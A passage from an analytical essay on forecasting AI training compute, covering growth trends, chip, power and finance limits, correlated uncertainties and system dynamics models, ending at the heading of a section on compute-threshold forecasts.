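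Forecasters of training compute have had to work from a short series before. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI cautioned that past trends could not show how long this growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

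The trend OpenAI found did stop soon, at least for a while. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's analysis used only 15 systems. It also cites a 2021 calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute should have grown more than 400-fold in the two and a half years between those systems. Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time had lengthened to over two years, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

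Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Starting in 2010 instead gave almost the same result, 5.6 months. How they grouped the models mattered more. A single line through all 79 models from 2016 to 2022 gave a doubling time of 6.7 months. When they separated 19 unusually large models from the rest, compute doubled every 10.7 months for the large models and every 5.9 months for the others.

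They acknowledged that they had first made this division by intuition and justified it afterwards with a statistical rule. The interval for the large models, 7.9 to 25.6 months, was also very wide, and they warned that the apparent slowdown could be noise. Among models that set new records for training compute, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015, about when the large-scale group began.

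*Trends in AI Supercomputers* later gave a figure of 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010, which is a doubling time of 5.9 months. The estimate from the longer series is much closer to this than the 3.4-month estimate or Lyzhov's. The comparison isn't exact, because the longer series includes many notable models that were never the largest of their time.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, so a forecaster may prefer an S-curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The most common form is the logistic curve:

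value = K / (1 + e^(−r × (x − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date when the value reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost exactly K × e^(r × (x − m)), which is ordinary exponential growth. Early data can therefore reveal r but not K, because a ceiling ten times higher with a suitably later midpoint produces practically the same early values.

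At 10% of its ceiling, an S-curve is only 10% below the exponential that it followed at first. At a third of the ceiling, the exponential is 1.5 times as high as the S-curve, a gap about as large as the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips. Some of those errors cancel in the total, so a forecaster might notice the gap earlier. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year at first, they would go from a third of the ceiling to half of it in only nine months, and could then double only once more.

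Even a visible slowdown doesn't prove that growth follows an S-curve. Growth fell from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. This could be the start of an S-curve's slowdown, or 2023 could have been a one-time surge followed by steady exponential growth. A logistic curve fitted to those years would produce a ceiling in either case, but the ceiling would depend heavily on how one treats 2023.

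When Epoch AI projected training compute 70 years ahead, it assumed that the fast trend would end after 8 to 18 years and growth would then return to the slower pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor density about every two years. The past data couldn't show when the fast trend would end, because evidence about a limit on growth has to come from outside the series, mainly from what companies can pay and what chip factories and power grids can deliver.

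## Projecting compute from spending, chip supply and power

A forecaster can look for outside evidence about future growth by splitting training compute into its inputs and projecting each of them. One way to split it is:

training compute = yearly spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × run length in years × share of compute given to the run

FLOP per dollar here counts only operations that chips actually perform, so it already accounts for utilization. For example, OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP that year, or 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A six-month training run on 40% of that compute would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as was used to train Grok 4.

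Growth factors multiply in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* overview estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows 3-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, and run length grows 1.4-fold. If the share given to the largest run stays constant, training compute grows 3 × 1.35 × 1.4 = 5.7-fold a year. Adding the percentage increases (200%, 35% and 40%) would give only 3.75-fold. Outsiders know less about the largest run's share than about any of the other inputs, and if it fell by a fifth every year, growth would drop to 4.5-fold.

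### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Forecasters can also project compute from the world's chip supply. Dean did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, but Dean's projections of chip production and ownership depend little on that story.

Dean split the growth of the world's computing capacity into chip efficiency (performance per unit of chip area) and chip production (the total area of chips made). He expected efficiency to grow 1.35-fold a year and production 1.65-fold, so capacity would grow about 2.25-fold. He also expected the leading developer's share of that capacity to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold.

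The projection multiplies growth in chip area by growth in efficiency, measured as performance per unit of area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but 2.4 times as large, so efficiency would rise only 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the full sixfold gain by the growth in chip area would have counted the larger chips twice.

Dean estimated the capacity available for a training run by multiplying the world's compute stock by the developer's share and by the fraction of that share used for training. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, he assumed a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, with 9% held by the leading developer and 40% of that used for the run, which gives 648,000 H100-equivalents. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilization, they would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months.

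### How the forecast has turned out

Later estimates let us check several of Dean's figures separately. Most of the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, but the power estimate comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's position in AI.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
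| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million (460,000 a year earlier × 3.4) | About 1.7 million |
| Power for AI data centers, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Largest that Epoch could estimate: 5 × 10^26 |

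Dean's forecast for the world's compute stock looks more accurate than it was because two errors largely canceled out. He started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch's later figures imply about 6.7 million, and he then underestimated growth. These errors won't keep canceling out. If the stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch expected in May, it will end the year at about 60 million, compared with the 40 million Dean forecast.

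Dean's power forecast was probably too low because he assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025. That is about half of Epoch's figure for an H100 and less than the roughly 830 watts per H100-equivalent for Blackwell chips.

The forecast seems to have missed most on the largest training run. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, judged compute growth to be mostly on pace but guessed that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. It called its uncertainty about this extremely wide. If the guess is right, and OpenAI's total compute grew about 4-fold in 2025, then the length of the largest run multiplied by its share of compute must have fallen by about three quarters. Dean had assumed that share would stay at 40%. Forecasts of training compute can therefore be wrong even when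 the forecast of the world's chips is good.

The group estimated that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, a lower grade than it gave compute alone. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. But it dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and skipped one about China's largest AI company for lack of data, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the compute forecast improved. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario if recent outside estimates are right, but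 that comparison also provides little evidence about compute.

Dean's 1.5-fold growth in the leading developer's share cannot continue indefinitely, because no share can exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, two leading companies start with a combined share of 20% and grow their compute a third faster than the world does. Their combined share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and roughly 80% in five.

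### How long a training run can get

The limit of about nine months on run length comes from a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time, but starting later allows the developer to use better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve g-fold a year, the best run length is:

best run length in years = 1 / ln g

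A training run is at its best length when one more week of training adds as much, in proportion, as a week's progress in chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold. Together, these rates give an improvement of about 4.05-fold a year and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

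To estimate when developers will reach the limit, Epoch fitted a trend to the training times of 38 frontier language models. It then repeatedly drew a possible trend and a possible limit at random and calculated when they would meet. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. From that date, the 5.7-fold growth in the earlier example would fall to about 4-fold.

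Epoch's limit on the length of a training run is flexible. Epoch assumed smooth progress in chips and algorithms, and noted that developers can add chips to a run that has already started. Dean's forecast includes a run of about 12 months, from April 2026 to March 2027, which is longer than Epoch's median limit but within its interval.

### Supply limits as ceilings

Supply limits enter a forecast as a minimum. A forecaster estimates how much new capacity each input would allow in a given year and uses the smallest figure:

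new capacity = smallest of (what buyers can finance, what factories can make, what sites can power)

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) used this approach, estimating separate limits from power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's training compute, and at 5-fold annual growth developers would reach that scale in early 2029. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the spending of 2025 and 2026. Its estimates of the starting point were also rough. According to Dean, it put Google's and Amazon's holdings at the start of 2024 at anywhere from 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents each.

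Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory with very dense connections. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it for AI chips. By April 2025 TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026, so forecasters could see this limit on chip supply more than a year and a half ahead. Dean expected TSMC to beat its plans and double capacity each year. He divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package, which gave his estimate that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year.

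More recent evidence on packaging is secondhand. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia's packaging allocation from TSMC doubled in 2025 and would grow 1.4-fold in 2026. With Dean's 1.35-fold gain in efficiency, Nvidia's output of computing power could grow only about 1.9-fold in 2026. Worldwide growth of 2.5-fold would require larger gains per chip or faster growth at Nvidia's competitors.

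Further ahead, the tightest manufacturing limit may be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the smallest features of advanced chips. Dean expected silicon wafer supply to start limiting AI chips only after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031 and that the chips they make from 2026 onward could draw a total of 780 to 870 gigawatts. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, they could draw at most 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the 373 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts.

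Europe 2031 calls this upper bound conservative, but it depends heavily on the assumption that AI chips get half of EUV capacity. If they got 35%, the ceiling would be 273 to 305 gigawatts, below the roughly 340 gigawatts the forecast requires on top of what existed in early 2026. Forecasters can watch for changes in this limit by checking orders for EUV machines and the utilization of packaging lines every quarter, as recommended in Enverus' *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a report from an energy data company.

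High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers expanded production lines 2.5-fold in 2024, so they can add a lot of capacity within a year. SK Hynix, the leading producer, projected that demand would grow more slowly afterwards, at 1.6-fold a year. Dean again assumed a doubling, reduced by a factor of 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make. In 2026, Europe 2031 still listed memory and packaging among the bottlenecks that keep chip output below what EUV machines would allow.

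When memory supply limits chip production, the number of chips that can be made depends on how much memory each one needs. In Dean's figures, an H100 has about 90 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, although both have the same computing speed. The same supply of memory can therefore equip 36% fewer H200s than H100s, so their total computing speed is also 36% lower.

Power has the longest lead time of these limits. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Europe 2031 assumes a longer wait in Europe, with most of the additional capacity from a 2026 policy decision coming online in 2030 or 2031. Installing the chips takes far less time. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. A forecaster can base the power ceiling for the next two years on sites already under construction,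 but after that has to discount announced projects because companies won't build all of them.

Epoch found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In June, it had reported that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months. Power capacity therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt at the record sites improved about 1.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing capacity doubled every nine months in earlier data, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. The capacity of a single site limits a training run only if the developer can't spread the run over several sites.

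Governments can limit the power available to new data centers, as Texas did when it paused grid approvals for them in August 2026. Such a pause affects new sites but leaves existing ones running, so most of its effect on installed capacity comes a year or two later. Suppose a state would have hosted a fifth of the capacity added worldwide in 2028. If half of that capacity is built elsewhere in 2028 and the rest slips into 2029, worldwide additions in 2028 fall by 10%. This holds only if power is the tightest limit. If chips are scarcer than sites, the chips go to other sites and the world total hardly changes. Europe 2031 uses the same reasoning to argue that hosting more data centers in Europe would change Europe's share of compute but not the total.

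How much finance limits compute growth depends mainly on a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need to borrow, raise equity or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate. But in August, an Epoch case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

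Over several years, finance becomes a tighter limit. Capital spending on AI was approaching 1% of world output in 2026. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they could keep increasing their own compute 4-fold a year only if this spending more than doubled every year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to grow to more than $4 trillion by 2029. Epoch considered that feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

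Lead times also affect how quickly investors fund larger projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check the returns before paying for the next one. If each tenfold step takes two years instead of one, compute grows 3.2-fold a year instead of 10-fold, even if every step succeeds.

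In 2026, chip supply seems to have been a tighter limit on compute than finance or demand. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had also risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Such a shortage makes spending a poor guide to compute. If a company triples its spending while rental prices rise by 30%, it gets only 2.3 times as many hours on the same type of chip. For 2027, projections of chip output therefore deserve more weight than announced budgets.

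### Random draws and linked inputs

Each factor and ceiling is uncertain, and forecasters often combine the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws behind Epoch's intervals for chip sales. The most common mistake is to draw linked inputs independently. Suppose training compute is the product of four factors, and the natural logarithm of each has a standard error of 0.1, or about 10%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total error is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. If they all move together, they add up to 0.4. The 90% interval is then a factor of 1.9 in either direction instead of 1.4. For cases in between, where every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the formula is:

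total log error = 0.1 × √(4 + 12ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.32, which is closer to the fully linked case than to the independent one.

The inputs to compute forecasts are often linked. An investment boom raises spending, packaging capacity and memory output together, and Dean used identical growth assumptions for packaging and memory. Errors also carry over from year to year. If a forecaster draws each year's growth rate independently with a log error of 0.1, the total log error after four years is 0.2, but it is 0.4 if the same wrong rate persists throughout.

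Some correlations between inputs make the interval narrower. In a shortage, higher spending pushes up prices, so errors in spending and in FLOP per dollar partly cancel out. Epoch's range of dates for reaching the run-length limit may be too wide for a similar reason. Epoch sampled the trend in training time and the limit separately, but faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit and might also discourage developers from lengthening their runs. The limit would then tend to be low when run length was growing slowly, which would narrow the range of dates.

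Treating ceilings as independent makes the forecast too low if they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each of four ceilings has a 50% chance of allowing 100 gigawatts of new capacity. The chance that all four allow it is 1 in 16 if they are independent, but 1 in 2 if they always rise and fall together.

A better simulation first draws a value for the shared cause, such as the strength of demand for AI, and then draws each input from a range that depends on that value. Short data series are rarely enough to estimate how strongly the inputs are linked, so a forecaster should report the forecast interval under several assumed correlations. Even then, a correlation can't represent delays, such as when spending in one year adds packaging capacity two years later.

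## Modelling feedback and delay with system dynamics

System dynamics is a simulation method that represents such delays explicitly. The modeller writes an equation for every stock and flow and calculates the stocks in short time steps. At each step, the flows change the stocks, which then help determine the next flows.

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. Reinforcing loops amplify a change. For example, more installed compute brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which add to installed compute. Balancing loops counteract a change. As installed compute approaches customer demand, operators have less reason to order chips. But if chips take a long time to install, operators may keep ordering after they already have enough on the way, and installed compute overshoots demand.

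### A small model of installed compute

Suppose that operators order chips, which enter a construction pipeline P and later become installed compute K. Two equations describe these stocks:

change in P per year = orders − P / build time

change in K per year = P / build time − K / service life

Orders depend on revenue R, expressed as the amount of installed compute it can pay for:

orders per year = K / service life + (R − K) / 1 year

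The first term replaces chips that retire. The second closes the gap between the compute that revenue can support and the compute already installed. Orders can't be negative or exceed the supply ceiling.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The build time is two years, the service life is five years, and factories can supply at most 40 units a year. While compute is scarce, each installed unit earns three times what it costs, so R is 3 × K. Customers' budgets limit R to 100.

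The model starts with 10 units installed and 10 in the pipeline. Revenue can support 30 units, so operators order 2 replacements and 20 additional units in the first year. Meanwhile 5 units leave the pipeline and start running, and 2 old ones retire. The second year therefore starts with 13 installed and 27 in the pipeline. Repeating the calculation gives this table, rounded to whole units:

| Year | Installed at start | Pipeline at start | Ordered | Completed | Retired |
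|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 27 | 29 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 42 | 40 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 61 | 40 | 31 | 8 |
| 5 | 63 | 71 | 40 | 35 | 13 |
| 6 | 85 | 75 | 32 | 38 | 17 |
| 7 | 106 | 69 | 15 | 35 | 21 |
| 8 | 119 | 50 | 4 | 25 | 24 |
| 9 | 120 | 29 | 4 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 | 111 | 18 | 11 | 9 | 22 |

The reinforcing loop dominates at first, and installed compute grows by an average of 58% a year up to the start of year 5. The overshoot is under way by year 6, when operators have 85 units installed and 75 more on the way. They still order another 32 because the installed 85 is less than the 100 that revenue can support. Installed compute peaks at 120, 20% above that level. Orders fall by about 90% between years 5 and 8, although customers spend as much as before. Someone who fitted a trend to the first five years would not have foreseen the overshoot or the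 fall in orders.

The overshoot disappears if operators subtract what is already in the pipeline, apart from the units they need to replace retiring chips. Installed compute then rises to 97 after ten years and never exceeds 100. This is hard in practice because a company knows its own pipeline but not its competitors'.

The table also contains a less obvious delay, because operators set their orders only once a year. If they adjusted orders continuously, the peak would be about 109. A modeller has to decide whether the one-year step represents real annual budgets or is just convenient.

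A chip shortage that slows growth may also prevent a later glut, because a limit on supply lowers the peak in installed compute. Installed compute peaks at 139 without a supply ceiling and at 112 with a ceiling of 30 units a year. A ceiling of 20 is just enough to replace the retirements from a stock of 100, so installed compute never goes above 100.

### Published models of data centers and AI growth

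The closest published counterpart to this example is *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, 2025), from the Norwegian company DNV. It simulates data centers from 1980 to 2060, with separate stocks for AI and general-purpose computing. In the model, operators want to add a certain number of data centers each year, and the scarcer of grid power and chips determines what fraction they can build.

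The model has five reinforcing and four balancing loops. In one of the reinforcing loops, chip makers' costs fall as their cumulative output grows, which makes computing cheaper, increases demand for data centers and leads to more chip orders. The cost per chip is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −λ. If λ were 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output would cut the cost by 20%. In one of the balancing loops, operators switch to more efficient chips when electricity takes up more of the price of computing, which brings energy costs back down.

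In the base run, energy demand from data centers more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060. AI overtakes general-purpose computing in the 2030s according to the paper's abstract, but in the 2040s, for power capacity, according to its results section. When Özgün and colleagues cut the available grid power to a half or a quarter, AI capacity fell but general-purpose capacity didn't.

They didn't report fitting the model to past data or testing it with a hindcast, so these results show what the equations imply but provide little evidence of their accuracy. A fourfold rise over 35 years is only about 4% a year. In the Europe 2031 forecast, the power capacity of AI data centers grows about twelvefold by 2031. DNV's figure includes ordinary computing, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

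Some other models are only qualitative. They consist of causal loop diagrams, which show what affects what and in which direction but have no equations to simulate. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, used a standard pattern from system dynamics in which a reinforcing loop drives growth until a balancing loop stops it. They identified six barriers to AI growth:

- diminishing returns to scale
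- a shortage of training data
- doubts about returns on investment
- a shortage of energy
- demands that companies answer for environmental damage
- organized public resistance

They argued that the industry's usual responses to such barriers let growth continue only temporarily and increase the risk of overshoot and collapse.

The diagrams can't show when a barrier will start to limit growth or how strongly. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues cited an estimate that AI data centers were about $500 billion short of the annual revenue they needed to break even, but spending on them has kept rising since then. Investors may still pull back, but forecasting when they will requires estimating how large a gap they will tolerate and for how long.

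Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, drew a causal loop diagram of how countries compete for control of AI. Growth in AI creates shortages of chips, electricity, water, skilled workers and data. Growth stalls unless a country invests enough to relieve these shortages, and continued growth creates new ones. These investments take different lengths of time, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for electricity. A rival's progress can also lead a country to expand its own capacity or attack the rival's.

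Clancy and Naugle hypothesize that AI capability will follow an S-curve, but they leave simulation for future work. In the supplement, *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, they compare their calculated training times with reported values for notable AI models released since 2024. The calculated times were 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported values, with an average of 1.05. This supports their formula for training time but doesn't test any of the feedback loops.

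The supplement uses a growth rate of 1.35-fold a year, which is how much median training compute grew from 2024 to 2025 among the notable models in the paper's sample. The same median grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, and the frontier trend is about 5-fold a year. The 2025 median comes from only 37 models, and developers have been disclosing less, so the 1.35 figure could reflect which models are in the sample as much as real growth. Over five years, 1.35-fold annual growth gives a 4.5-fold increase, while 5-fold annual growth gives a 3,125-fold increase. The choice of growth rate would therefore affect a simulation more than most of the arrows in the diagram would.

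DNV's model treats government regulation as an outside influence, but regulation can also respond to AI growth. Let C be AI capacity and L the strength of restrictions on the same scale. Suppose capacity grows in proportion to the part that restrictions don't yet cover, and governments tighten restrictions in proportion to the same gap:

change in C per year = a × (C − L)

change in L per year = c × (C − L)

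Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at a rate of a − c. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.3, the gap grows by 20% a year and regulation never catches up. If c is 0.8, the gap shrinks and capacity levels off. With an initial gap of 10, capacity would rise by another a × 10 / (c − a), or 16.7 units. In this model, stricter rules at the start only delay growth, and whether it ever stops depends on how quickly governments respond compared with how quickly AI grows.

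### Investment that responds to expected returns

Operators in the small model order chips because of their current revenue, but real investors also pay for data centers because of revenue they expect later. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, an economic model, represents this second motive.

GATE has its own stock equation for compute. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), it is equivalent to:

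change in compute stock per year = investment × compute per dollar − 0.3 × compute stock

The 0.3 means that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, compared with 20% in the small model. GATE has no construction pipeline. It represents the difficulty of fast expansion as a rising cost. If g is the new compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost per unit is higher than in a small purchase by this factor:

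cost factor = [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × g)

Here a sets the strength of the effect, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch puts χ above 2. With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, each unit costs 2.3 times the normal price if the additions equal the existing stock, and 4.3 times if they are twice that stock.

The main loop is reinforcing. Investment adds compute, compute lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximize the value of present and future consumption. In the standard version, the planner foresees the future perfectly, so investment can come years before any revenue, and the kind of overshoot shown in the table can't happen.

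GATE's investment figures are far above actual investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that the model's planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. Actual capital spending on AI was only approaching 1% of world output in 2026. The default settings also gave economic growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. When they assumed both that companies capture only part of the benefits of their research and that investors are unsure how much work AI can automate, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output. They couldn't identify the main reason for the remaining difference from actual investment.

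Epoch AI chose the parameters of its GATE model from published evidence and expert opinion instead of fitting the model to a historical series. It set one parameter, the share of tasks already automated, so that the model's spending on compute matched the actual share of world output, but the investment path was still unrealistic. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, recommends reading the results as a qualitative description of AI's dynamics.

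Users can add a cap on training runs or a tax on hardware to GATE, but GATE's planner, who maximizes everyone's consumption, responds to a cap differently from competing companies, which might look for loopholes or move abroad. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub noted that the paper doesn't treat the planner's choices as a stand-in for a market, and that this limits the policy questions it can address.

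### Why past fit does not settle policy response

Two hypothetical models describe a country that makes some of its own AI chips and imports the rest. In model A, domestic output grows 40% a year whatever happens to imports. In model B, it also grows 40% a year while imports are available, but cutting them off makes chips scarce, which raises prices, attracts investment and lifts growth to 60%.

Both models give identical figures for the years before the cut, so they fit those years equally well. But after five years without imports, domestic output has grown 1.4^5 = 5.4-fold in model A and 1.6^5 = 10.5-fold in model B. More data from before the cut wouldn't help to choose between them, because the loop that distinguishes model B was inactive then.

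The choice of model can even determine whether the policy appears to work. Suppose the country makes 10 units a year at the time of the cut and would otherwise have kept importing 40 a year. Without the cut, it would get 94 units in the fifth year, 54 from its own factories and 40 from imports. With the cut, it would get 54 units in model A, 43% less than without the cut, but 105 in model B, 12% more.

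Even in model B, the cut reduces the country's total supply over the five years, from 353 units to 253, although by the end the yearly flow is higher than it would have been without the cut. An official who wants to delay a rival for three years could therefore support the cut under either model, but one worried about the next decade needs to know which model is right.

Evidence from after the cut comes slowly because output in the two models differs by only 14% after one year and 31% after two, while outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed fourfold. The same percentage error every year wouldn't affect the estimated growth rate, but a change in analysts' methods could hide the difference between the models or create a false one. Records of factory construction and equipment orders may show a response earlier. The models alone can't show whether China's chip makers have responded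 to the actual export controls as in model B.

### Tests that a modeller can still run

A modeller can't observe the response to a policy in advance but can still test whether a model is internally sound. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) cites an established literature on such tests, including Senge and Forrester (1980).

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. In the small model, R − K is an amount of compute, so the ordering rule has to divide it by a time to get orders per year. The AI sovereignty supplement makes a unit error when it gives the size of training datasets in FLOP, although a dataset contains tokens or examples. It also assumes that only 10% of operational compute does useful work, but then leaves 0.4 units at 0.4 instead of reducing them to 0.04. Checking units catches the first mistake but not the second, which can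 be found only by redoing the arithmetic.

In an extreme-conditions test, nobody orders chips and the pipeline is empty, so installed compute should shrink toward zero and never become negative. The small model passes with a five-year service life, as 100 units shrink to 33 after five years. It fails with a six-month service life because a one-year time step retires twice as many chips as exist, a problem that a shorter step fixes.

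In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies uncertain inputs across their plausible ranges and records how much the results change. In DNV's runs, doubling the speed of new chips hardly increased energy demand, but halving it made energy demand collapse. The collapse may have a real economic cause, such as computing becoming too expensive to sell, but it could also come from a threshold hidden in the equations. Özgün and colleagues varied grid power, chip efficiency and chip speed separately, so their runs don't show what happens if two of these fall short together.

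Holding revenue in the small model at its first-year level of 30 removes the reinforcing loop through revenue, and installed compute eventually settles at 30 instead of 100. The loop therefore causes all the growth beyond 30. In DNV's base run, grid power never limits construction, so removing that limit would change nothing. Only the runs with reduced grid power show the effects of grid bottlenecks.

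DNV's simulation starts in 1980, so a hindcast could compare its first four decades with records of data center energy use. For compute, reproducing the 2023 surge in chip sales from earlier data would support the feedback loops that were active at the time, but not model B's response to an import cut that had not yet happened.

### Diagrams drafted by language models

Drawing a causal loop diagram from reports and interviews takes a lot of work. In March 2025, Schoenberg and colleagues tested whether 11 language models could do it by having them turn a written description into causal links and follow instructions about the diagram. The best overall, a preview of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 92.9%. OpenAI's o1 got every causal translation right. GPT-4o found all the links but sometimes got their signs wrong when the text described a decrease. For example, if fewer chips lead to less compute,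 the link is positive because both quantities move in the same direction.

*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used 53 tests and required an exact match with the expected variables, links and signs. The eight ranked commercial models scored 75% to 89%. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly translated all 24 descriptions of whole systems. But no model passed more than two of the three tests of causal reasoning, which included telling direct effects from indirect ones, and four of the eight commercial models failed all three. Three tests are too few to measure this ability well, and newer models may do better.

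Language models also tend to add too many links, which is a more practical problem. When the instructions limited the number of links, the commercial models exceeded the limit about a third of the time. In a policy model, an invented link can create a feedback loop that nobody proposed.

Even a perfect score would only mean that a diagram matches its source text. A language model should draw model A from a report which claims that import cuts don't affect domestic chip production, and model B from one which claims that scarcity stimulates production, and both diagrams would get full marks. Language models are therefore useful for drafting a diagram or listing rival ones, as long as someone checks every link against evidence.

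### Equations partly learned by neural networks

A modeller may know some of the equations but not others. In the compute model, chips must enter and leave the pipeline in a fixed way, whereas the rule for orders is a guess. One proposal is to keep the known equations and let a neural network learn the missing rule:

orders = neural network (revenue, installed compute)

The computer simulates the whole model, compares the result with the data and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Because the stock equations stay fixed, the network can't predict installed chips that were never ordered, and it has less to learn than a network that must predict everything.

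The evidence that this works with small datasets comes from simulated physics and ecology, such as predator and prey populations. The researchers generated the data from known equations, so they could check whether the network had found the right rule. Nobody knows the true rule for chip orders, and most of the data are estimates.

The chip sales record is also short. A small network with two inputs and five internal units has 21 adjustable numbers, more than the 14 full quarters in the January 2026 table. Many different networks would fit such a record almost perfectly but give different forecasts. Modellers can reduce this problem by restricting the network, for instance by requiring that orders never fall when revenue rises.

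Such restrictions don't help with policies that have no precedent. A network trained on years of open trade has no data on how orders change after an import cut, so its forecast depends on how it happens to extrapolate. With so little data, it is better to write two or three explicit ordering rules and run the model with each, so that anyone who disagrees with a forecast can see which rule produced it.

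## Forecasting how many models a compute threshold will cover

The same total compute can go into a few huge training runs or many smaller ones, so forecasting the number of models above a threshold also requires forecasting how developers divide compute among models. Two forecasts from spring 2025 do this, both using Epoch AI's database of notable models.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

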